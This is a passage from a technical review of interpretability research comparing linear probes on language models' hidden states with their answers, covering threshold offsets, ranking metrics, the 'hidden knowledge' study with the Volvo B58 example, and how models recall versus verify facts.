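If the threshold causes the errors, accuracy should change with the offset while the ranking stays about the same. Villuri and colleagues tested five models, varying the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of those words. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance.

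Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a model that gives the same answer to every question in a balanced test must score 50%. The stronger evidence is that accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC. Changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold and left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect. For the smallest model, the offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79, so the examples reordered some trials, but accuracy was close to what a new threshold alone achieved. When the model reasoned at length before answering, accuracy reached 90.2%, higher than any single threshold on the original margin could achieve.

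The offset doesn't seem to come from training models to please users. The 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before that stage of training, and answered YES to nearly everything.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, moved the threshold inside the network, which Villuri and colleagues did not attempt. They asked 44 open models whether a tool would help in a described situation, such as using a humidifier in a dry room. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well it tells two kinds of case apart) from its criterion (how much evidence it needs before saying yes). The standard formulas are

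sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where H is the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is correct, F is the share when it is wrong, and z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. A model with H = 98% and F = 84% has a sensitivity of about 1.05, and so does one with H = 70% and F = 30%. The first has a criterion of about −1.5 and is right 57% of the time on a balanced test. The second has a criterion of 0 and is right 70% of the time.

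Adding a direction to a model's hidden states shifted its threshold. Dong and colleagues then trained four models to imitate their own shifted versions, which built the shift into the weights without a significant change in sensitivity, or how well the models ranked cases. This is causal evidence that the threshold can move separately from the ranking, although the questions were about when to act rather than whether a claim is true.

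Most of these models leaned towards "no", so a bias towards "yes" is not universal. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B leaned in opposite directions. Some of the lean is a preference for the word itself. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, four models still favoured "no", even though "no" now meant using it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a similar effect in ten frontier models judging moral dilemmas, where the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the response.

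### Clues in the visible text

A probe may also beat a query because the text itself reveals the label. Villuri and colleagues found this when they had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. As a control, they trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answer, such as length, format and completeness.

Judged by keyword matching, the visible features predicted correctness on new proof structures with an AUC of 0.870, and the hidden states with 0.856. When two other language models judged correctness strictly, the AUCs for the 4-billion-parameter model were 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the visible features didn't help. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot without examining the network's internals.

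Keyword matching also marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, while the strict judges marked only 5.5%. Its labels depend partly on whether an answer contains particular words, so a probe can predict them by detecting those words. A successful probe in this setting is therefore no evidence of knowledge missing from the output, though the audit doesn't show that the hidden states lacked information about correctness.

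A probe can also predict the label from features of the question. If a test mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended, a mention of a recent year predicts a wrong answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier given the question's year, subject, length and keywords.

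Some probes pass controls of this kind. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods of detecting false output on six datasets. Four of the datasets put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on text similarity reached an AUC of 0.98. On HaluBench, where models wrote their own answers, the similarity score was at chance, but two probes trained with labels, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, reached about 0.91. The control was weak because it measured only text similarity, and a trained classifier might have found other clues in the answers. On RAGTruth, another dataset of free answers, no method did significantly better than chance.

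*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* looked at the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before most responses had stated an answer. Hidden states predicted correctness 0.118 AUC better than a word-frequency classifier given the same text, but they did not outperform every method that used only the visible text.

### Evidence in the likelihood of a claim

Asking a question is only one way to get factual information from a model's output. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, instead measure how likely the model is to write a claim after each of two introductions:

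evidence = log P(claim | "The following statement is factually true:") − log P(claim | "The following statement is factually false:")

They divide this by the number of tokens and average it over five wordings of the introductions. A sigmoid then turns it into a probability:

p(true) = σ(evidence + log prior odds)

The prior odds are the number of true claims expected for each false one.

The subtraction removes much of what makes a whole sentence's probability a poor guide to truth. Suppose a claim in common words has an average log probability per token of −2.0 after "true" and −2.4 after "false", while a claim full of rare names has −5.0 and −5.4. The rare names lower both likelihoods, but the evidence is 0.4 for each claim. With even prior odds, both claims get a 60% probability of being true. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast and notes that it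 works even for models that don't reliably follow a question-and-answer format.

Srey and colleagues tested the contrast on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its average AUC was 0.689, compared with 0.631 for the likelihood after "true" alone. P(True), the method of asking the model whether a claim is true, reached 0.694 when normalised against the probability of "false". The contrast was better calibrated than P(True), with an average error of 0.115 versus 0.206. In English it also ranked claims better, with an AUC of 0.778 versus 0.744.

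The prior odds act like a threshold. They add the same amount to every claim's score, so they change the probabilities without changing the ranking. When Srey and colleagues assumed even odds but varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90%, the calibration error rose to 0.4 at the extremes. Supplying the correct odds reduced the error to as little as 0.04 and left the AUC unchanged.

These results show that output likelihoods contain factual evidence that a plain query can miss. The comparison didn't test whether a probe could find more, since all nine methods used outputs. The evidence was also weak in Hindi and Thai, where AUCs were near 0.6 and calibration error was low partly because the probabilities stayed close to 50%.

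### From logic to stored facts

The evidence for a bad threshold comes mainly from tests of logical validity, where the model can work out the answer from the premises it is given, whereas a question about a capital city requires a fact stored in the weights. Villuri and colleagues also tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether their results hold for natural questions with less certain labels.

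*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares probes with models' answers on factual statements. Six families of models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, judged 748 pairs of true and false statements on varied subjects. The probes and the answers used the same prompt and token position. When the paper's sensitivity scores are converted to AUC, the final versions of the models range from about 0.83 to 0.92 for the answers' margins and from 0.88 to 0.94 for the probes.

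Most of the factual information had reached the output here too, but the probes still scored about 0.02 to 0.06 higher. For Qwen3-8B, which appears in both studies, the gap was about 0.04 on facts and 0.008 on logic. The studies used different prompts and probes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gap may not shrink to almost nothing on stored facts as it did on logic. The probes were also trained on labelled statements of the same kind, which may explain some of the gap.

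Laubrock found failures on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," that a wrong threshold cannot explain. Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model (a model before it is trained as an assistant). A threshold offset could explain why one base model, Apertus, nearly always answered "False", but not why its margin had an AUC of only about 0.27. An AUC that low means the model usually ranked the false statement of a pair as more likely to be true, and shifting every margin by the same amount cannot change their order. Training on example dialogues made the ranking almost perfect, while the probe's accuracy stayed at its maximum.

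Villuri and colleagues found an even stronger reversal when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each, and a new threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

When a model only partly solves a problem, a probe can separate true claims from false ones better than the model's output does. In one small task, an ant makes two or three moves on a grid, and the model must judge a claim about where it ends up. The smallest model again answered YES every time. Its margin had an AUC of 0.587, while the probe reached 0.704. Changing the threshold could recover little, because the output ranked the claims poorly. With four to six moves, the probe fell to 0.581, close to what Villuri and colleagues call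 absence.

Even where the threshold was well placed, the query and the probe failed on partly different questions. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 of the 1,200 logic questions wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). Since the probe was right on 95.0% of all questions, it must have missed about 30 that the model answered correctly. This resembles, on a much smaller scale, the heterogeneity that Liu and colleagues found in older models, and the possible explanations are the same.

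Correcting the threshold removes one reason to suspect that the model is concealing information, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the representation the probe measures. When a model must produce a name from memory, no single yes-no margin decides the answer. On such factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured an average relative gap of 40% between scores from hidden states and output probabilities.

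## Facts that a model can rank but does not produce

Volvo Buses makes a bus called the Volvo B58, and BMW makes an engine called the B58. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states scored "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer the model had written.

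Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for facts that a model's hidden states contain but its output does not show. Their study is the strongest evidence that models have such knowledge, partly because they compare the hidden states and the output on the same answers.

### Counting correctly ranked pairs

Whether a model answers a question correctly can depend on how the question is worded and on chance in sampling. Gekhman and colleagues therefore score a whole set of plausible answers. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and count how often the correct one scores higher:

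K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K* is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. K resembles AUC, but it compares answers to the same question, so a scoring method's ability to distinguish easy questions from hard ones does not raise K.

The value of K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model outputs, while internal methods can also use its hidden states. In this sense, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method has a higher average K than any external method, by more than chance would explain.

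The study used three external methods and one internal method, a linear probe. The first external method, generation probability, multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second, a per-token version, takes the geometric mean of those probabilities so that long answers aren't penalised. The third, P(True), prompts the model to judge a proposed answer and measures the probability of "correct" relative to "incorrect".

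These are the scores for the Volvo question:

| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | Per-token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
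| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Per-token probability also puts "Volvo" just behind "BMW Group", which lowers K to 2/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which doesn't count. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so its K* is 1.

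All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so applying a cut-off of 0.5 to each answer separately would have rejected all six. K measures only the order of the scores.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. Such questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. Each model's test set had about 1,700 questions, each worded in only one way.

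For every question, the researchers collected 1,000 random samples and the greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at each step. For 64% of questions, the recorded answer was missing from this set, so they added it. A larger model from a different family, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each answer matched the recorded one. The researchers checked 1,080 of these judgments by hand and estimated that between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the type of question.

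The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly with its greedy answer. For each question, they used that correct answer and a wrong one sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. If the wrong answers had come mainly from questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to recognise unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers. They also kept test facts out of the training set, including marriages with the spouses reversed.

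### How much the probe added

The probe had a higher average K than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average lead was 40% in relative terms, as in a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

In 56% of questions, every answer the model generated was wrong. Once the researchers added the recorded answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in about 9% of questions. A stricter count included only questions where the model had sampled no correct answer in any wording, the recorded answer had a generation probability below 1%, and K* was 1. These made up 7.2% of questions.

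Chance is unlikely to explain these cases. For the marriage questions alone, the judge rejected about 311,000 answers, an average of more than 100 per question. A random ranking would rarely put the one correct answer above so many wrong ones, although some questions, like the one about the Volvo, had only a few wrong answers.

The probe was less useful for choosing among answers the model had actually written. This table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with each way of choosing:

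| Way of choosing | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest generation probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, recorded answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

Choosing answers with the probe improved on the greedy answer by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. It improved on choosing by generation probability by only 1.4 points. The comparison leaves out P(True), the best of the external methods.

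Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point when the probe was used to choose its answers. K counts every pair, but choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first, so a scoring method can improve the ranking a great deal without changing the top answer. Picking correctly whenever possible would have reached 44.3% on average, so the probe often missed a correct answer that was available.

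### Judging an answer and generating it

P(True) had a higher K than the other external methods in every combination of model and question type. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" has a generation probability near zero, but P(True) ranks it joint first. Both scores come from the model's output, so some of the knowledge that seems hidden is missing only from the generation probabilities. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, so the abilities to generate an answer and to judge it may also develop separately.

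The 40% gap is measured against P(True) wherever P(True) is the best external method, so this difference between outputs doesn't explain the gap. But the definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to beat every possible external one, and the study fully tested only three. It also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, which worked poorly in early tests. A better question or a few worked examples in the prompt might narrow the gap.

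Taken literally, the definition may be almost impossible to satisfy. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, and there are far more logits than numbers in that state, so the full list of logits is usually enough to calculate it. A classifier that used the full list could match a probe on that layer while still counting as external. The result is better read as a comparison between a trained probe and a few simple ways of using the output.

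### Picking the right answer from thirty

In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with fewer samples. They drew 30 responses to each question and used a probe to choose one. They had trained the probe to detect errors from the hidden states at the answer's tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

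When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and gave the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. The probe chose "Blaenavon". On TriviaQA questions where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer but produced the right one at least once, the greedy answer was correct 11% of the time and the probe's choice was correct 53% of the time.

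That comparison makes the probe look better than it is. Orgad and colleagues selected these questions because the model usually got them wrong, so almost any departure from its usual answer would help. Even a random choice among the 30 responses was right 15% of the time. A method with no information about Wales that gave each distinct answer a single score would have picked "Blaenavon" half the time. On questions that the model mostly answered correctly, the probe was right 89% of the time, compared with 99% for a majority vote.

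The results for all TriviaQA questions are a fairer test:

| Model | Greedy answer | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama3-8B | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 69% | 71% | 73% |

The probe beat the majority vote only for the two models trained to follow instructions, by four points for one and two points for the other. It could not select a correct answer when all 30 responses were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues extended the test to such questions by adding the recorded answer to the responses.

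### Why a new threshold would not help

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* traced most of the smallest model's failure on yes-no logic questions to a threshold offset. A threshold offset can't explain a gap in K, because K depends only on the order of the answers. A constant bias towards "correct" doesn't change P(True)'s ranking either, because it shifts every logit margin equally and converting the margins to probabilities preserves their order. No threshold could fix the P(True) scores in the Volvo example, because a wrong answer ties for first place.

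A bias that affects some answers more than others can change their order. "Volvo Buses" is a rarer name than "BMW", which may lower its generation probability regardless of what the model has stored about the B58. Srey and colleagues compare the likelihood of the same words after two introductions, which removes much of this effect, but the external methods did not include this comparison.

The treatment of ties could also make P(True) look worse than it is. Giving half credit for a tie would raise its K in the Volvo example from 5/8 to 5.5/8. Many answers may have P(True) scores close to 1, where small differences are easily lost. The average effect of ties on K isn't known.

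### What else the probe might have learned

The design rules out several simple explanations. The probe couldn't have memorised the test facts, and it couldn't succeed by recognising easy questions, because it compared answers to the same question. It also did more than reproduce the generation probability. It gave the top rank to some answers that the model had never generated, whereas adding a recorded answer that the model hadn't sampled never raised K* for generation probability.

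But unlike P(True), the probe learned from labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues did not report results for P(True) with worked examples in the prompt, or for a version of the model trained to judge answers on the same 2,000 questions. On the logic task, worked examples moved the threshold but barely changed the ranking, so they might not help P(True) much here. Training the model to judge answers would be a stronger test.

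A probe may also have learned to prefer answers that look like database entries. Every correct training example exactly matched a recorded answer, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd or badly formed text. The same preference would help at test time, because the recorded answers that the researchers added are database entries. It would not easily explain how a recorded answer outscores every wrong answer when many of the wrong answers are also well-formed names.

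In the Volvo example, the simpler rule of preferring answers that repeat a word from the question would match the probe's K of 8/8, because both correct answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do. A probe could learn this rule from its training questions, since some products carry their maker's name and some spouses share a surname. The researchers removed questions that contained the whole recorded answer, but partial matches like this one remained. However, authors rarely share a word with the titles of their books, and the probe was also ahead on questions about authors.

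A classifier given only the text of the question and answer could show how much such clues contribute, but the study did not report one. When Villuri and colleagues' models wrote their own conclusions, visible features of the answers did at least as well as hidden states.

K is defined over all plausible answers, but the only wrong answers in its estimate are ones the model generated. This biases the comparison against the generation probability, because the wrong answers were selected by how likely the model was to write them, while the recorded answer is included regardless. Leaving out other wrong answers also makes a K* of 1 easier to achieve. On this question, a K* of 1 shows only that the probe scored "Volvo Buses" above four alternatives, three of them versions of BMW. Scania makes buses too, and the probe might have scored "Scania" above "Volvo Buses" if it had been in the set.

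Cho and colleagues found that probes were far better than P(True) only on questions that invite common misconceptions. Wrong answers sampled from the model itself pose a similar problem, because the associations that produced them also favor them over the right answer. This may help explain why the gap is larger here than in other comparisons.

### Later tests of the same idea

If probes read information specific to one model, those trained on that model's hidden states should predict its correct answers better than those trained on another model's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training probes on the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. For two of the three models, probes trained on another model's hidden states predicted success on factual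 questions about as well as probes trained on the model's own.

The models tended to succeed on the same questions, agreeing in about 80% of factual cases, so one model's chance of success was a good guide to another's. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in predicting its success. The advantage appeared on all three factual datasets but not in mathematics. This suggests that some of the signal comes from a model's own memory, but the evidence concerns the chance of a correct answer, not the ranking of several proposed answers.

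*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. As Ashuach and colleagues summarise it, when a model gives a false answer because it retrieved the wrong fact, its hidden states look the same as for a correct answer. The association between "B58" and BMW should produce such an error, yet the probe gave "BMW" a score of only 0.024. Cases where a probe ranks a never-generated answer first also suggest that such errors can sometimes be told apart from correct answers, unless the probe is using clues in the wording.

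Other work supports the idea that models store facts they fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark that separates facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't recall. They concluded that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts tested, and that many errors were failures of recall. Reasoning before answering corrected a substantial fraction of these failures.

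Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning brought out correct answers to simple factual questions that the models otherwise almost never reached. This evidence doesn't depend on a probe, because the model itself writes the answer. Some facts missing from a model's direct answers can therefore still appear in its output when it reasons first. However, false statements during the reasoning made a false final answer more likely.

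*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, trained a model to give reliable, direct answers about facts it had seldom recalled. The method can reward only the correct answers that the model produces, so it would help little with an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples.

These results do not show that "Volvo Buses" was present in Gemma's hidden states while the model was writing "BMW". The probe scored a text in which the researchers had already written "Volvo Buses", and reading that name may have triggered an association with the B58 that the question alone did not. In that case, the fact would be stored in the model's weights, but the model would not have retrieved it when answering the question.

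## Recalling a fact and recognising one

Completing "The capital of France is" requires a model to produce a name that isn't in the text, whereas answering "Is Paris the capital of France?" only requires it to judge a name that is. Psychologists call these tasks recall and recognition, and language model researchers call them generation and verification. A query often tests generation, while a probe usually works on text that already includes the answer. If models generate and verify facts by different computations, queries and probes could give different results even if nothing distorts the output.

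### From "France" to "Paris"

In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues divided factual recall into stages, and several other groups gave similar accounts over the next two years. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise them in three steps:

1. Early attention layers gather the subject's name into its last token. "Angela Merkel" needs this step, whereas "France" is usually a single token.
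2. Early MLPs add facts about the subject to the hidden state at that token. For France, these might include Paris, the euro and the French language.
3. Information about the relation, here "capital of", reaches the last token of the prompt. From there, the model picks the matching fact out of the subject's hidden state, which raises the logit of "Paris".

When the relation comes after the subject, as in "France's capital is", the model may also look up the fact at the relation or at the last token.

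Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that GPT-2 small looks up a fact in its late layers even when the prompt gives the relation before the subject. They gave the 12-layer model 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". After each layer, they multiplied the hidden state at the last token by the output matrix to see which words scored highest. The country's name became prominent at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, brought "France" to the last token. One of them already turned some countries into their capitals. The MLP in layer 10 then pushed the hidden state away from "France" and towards "Paris".

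The evidence for that last step is indirect. Lv and colleagues used regression to split the MLP's output into a part that rescales earlier contributions and a remainder. In the plane defined by the output vectors of the country and the capital, the remainder pointed roughly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would mean the same direction). For the MLP's full output, the similarity was 0.361.

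Several moderate contributions can also add up to make an answer the model's top prediction. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) called the mechanisms of recall "additive". Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had already measured contributions that pulled in opposite directions. They prompted Pythia-1.4b with a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked it for the capital of Poland. For each of the model's 384 attention heads, they calculated how much it added to the logit of "Warsaw" minus that of "London". Some heads consistently pushed the prediction towards the memorised capital, and others pushed it towards the one in the prompt.

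When Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's city 88% of the time and the memorised one 4%. Memory and context are at least partly separate prediction pathways in this model, since disrupting memory left the use of context working. But neither pathway involves a judgement about truth. The memory head promotes geographical information in general, and the model gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in its training text.

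Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer lowers the probability of correct answers. When they removed this effect from GPT-2 small, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. The last layer adds very common words, such as "and", to the hidden state and moves it towards an average of the whole vocabulary. Lv and colleagues interpret this as protection against overconfidence, because training penalises a confident wrong prediction heavily. The effect would make the output less confident than the earlier layers without favouring a false capital, so it doesn't appear to be concealment.

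### Spare routes to the same fact

The early accounts place each step fairly definitely in the network. Hochman and colleagues tested how definite these places are, using 2,000 prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they held the hidden states at her name constant from a given layer upwards and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the name needed no processing beyond about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen.

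They then looked for earlier layers that the model could do without. To skip a layer, they replaced its hidden states with those from a run of the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer stayed "German", the model didn't need that layer to get from Merkel's name to the answer. The remaining layers formed a path of about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors. Most facts therefore needed several layers, and many paths skipped layers in between.

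When the search could end at later layers, it found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended nine or ten layers deeper. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path also worked when joined to the late part of the other.

A model can therefore reach the same fact in several ways. Hochman and colleagues found the alternatives only by interfering with the network, so they could not tell whether the model uses them in an ordinary run. The alternatives lead to the same answer, so they don't explain why a query and a probe would disagree. But they support the warning from Barez and colleagues that an answer can survive ablation because of redundancy.

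### Does recall need a verdict?

These steps only require "Paris" to score higher than any other candidate. They don't require the model to judge that Paris is the true answer, and they would produce a popular misconception just as readily.

Verification requires a "yes" or "no" answer, which a model could reach in two ways. It could retrieve "Paris" and compare it with the name in the question, much as Ravfogel and colleagues proposed for the truth signal in their toy transformer. Or it could measure how strongly the name in the question is associated with the capital of France, without retrieving an answer of its own. If models always retrieve an answer first, they should rarely be able to verify a fact that they can't generate.

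If recall involves no checking, a model should often miss a false claim when the question is about something else. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report this pattern in Minerva-7B, an Italian model. They put falsehoods about 25 facts into five kinds of prompt. When they presupposed the falsehood, as in asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When they stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model repeated it for between one and four of the 25.

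The paper states that all five kinds of prompt end with the same question, but the London example asks for a population instead of a capital. The change of question may therefore explain as much of the difference between prompts as the hidden assumption does. The test also covers only one model and a small set of facts.

In all 18 cases, the true answer was among the ten words most favoured by at least one of the model's late hidden states. This doesn't show that the model had checked the claim, since the phrase "capital of France" could make "Paris" more likely by association alone. Davide and Collovà then removed the direction for the false name from the hidden states. Across all five kinds of prompt, this corrected 11 of the 25 wrong answers in which the truth was readable, while removing a random direction corrected none. The true and false names seem to compete for the output here, as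 "Warsaw" and "London" did in Pythia.

### Verified first, forgotten last

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, so that no model could have seen them before. For each fact, they wrote ten training sentences that only stated it. They then tested separately whether models could give the answer, confirm the correct answer and reject a wrong one. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and came in two sizes from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

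The first phase taught the models the facts. In every model, verification improved before generation, and for a period the model verified facts well above chance but generated almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, although it lasted to the end in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the training text, fell steadily throughout and did not reflect the gap.

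In the second phase, Davidson and colleagues trained the models further on unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off at a much higher level. Verification levelled off higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and trained the models only on the new versions. The models then generated the new answer and practically stopped generating the old one. When asked to verify answers, however, they accepted both the old and the new. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that none of the training sentences marked the old answer as wrong.

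A general bias towards "yes" could also make a model accept both answers, but a test of larger models suggests this is not the full explanation. Davidson and colleagues asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families whether a given song held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it held that place in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten, whereas a general bias towards "yes" should affect both kinds of wrong song equally. The difference was largest for songs that held the place one week away, and it faded by five weeks.

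GPT 5.4 also showed a gap between recalling and recognising the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It generated the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking GPT 5.4 about each claim would identify the right person in about 70% of cases. It would favour the wrong person in 2.4%, and in the rest it would accept both claims or neither. These figures are calculated from the acceptance and rejection rates, assuming that the model's two verdicts are independent.

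The models verified many facts that they couldn't yet produce, which suggests that verification doesn't always involve retrieving an answer and then comparing it. But Davidson and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, so a model might have recalled possible answers while verifying, or checked them while generating. Neither test therefore isolates a single computation.

### One store with two rules

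A single store of associations can produce this pattern, even though it looks like evidence for two pathways. Suppose the store gives each possible answer a strength, and the two tasks apply different rules to those strengths. To generate, the model picks the strongest answer. To verify, it accepts any answer with a strength above 0.5. If the old answer has a strength of 0.6 after an update and the new one has 0.9, the model generates only the new answer but accepts both.

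Davidson and colleagues draw a similar contrast from research on databases of facts. Predicting a missing entry only requires the true entry to score higher than the false ones, whereas judging whether a single entry is true requires a cut-off score.

A single store can also explain why verification comes first and lasts longer. To generate a name, the model has to rank it above every rival, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them is strong by chance. To verify a name, the model only has to assess the one in the question. To see how large the difference can be, suppose the strengths of wrong answers follow a normal distribution, and the strength of the right answer has the same spread but a higher average. In verification, half the proposed answers are right, the wrong ones are chosen at random, and the model accepts any answer whose strength is above the midpoint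 between the two averages. In generation, the right answer must be the strongest of 10,000 candidates.

| How far the right answer's average strength is above that of wrong answers (in standard deviations) | Proposed answers judged correctly | Right answer generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 84% | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 56% |
| 5 | 99% | 86% |

As training strengthens a fact, the model moves down the table. It gets better at verifying the fact first, then at generating it, and the gap between the two closes. If unrelated training then weakens the fact, the model moves back up, losing the ability to generate the fact before the ability to verify it. The gap is wider for names that span several tokens. If a model gives each of a name's four tokens a probability of 80%, the whole name has a probability of only 41%, while a "yes" takes a single token.

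If this account is correct, a language model should usually accept its own wrong answers when asked to verify them, because any answer that the store ranks first must have a high strength. Rejecting them would require information that generation didn't use, so frequent rejections could count against the account. The tests of invented facts used wrong answers prepared in advance, so they provide little evidence about how a model judges its own.

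The Volvo example from Gekhman and colleagues leaves the question open. P(True) was high for "BMW", as we would expect if the model used a single store. But it was slightly higher for "Volvo Buses", which fits a single store only if something else, such as the length of the name, made the model less likely to generate it.

It is hard to tell from test results alone whether generation and verification use one store or two pathways, so the next step is to check whether they fail together when the network is damaged.

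### What happens when parts of the network are removed

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Developers often have one model grade another's output, and the grade can change with the format the grader is asked to answer in. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

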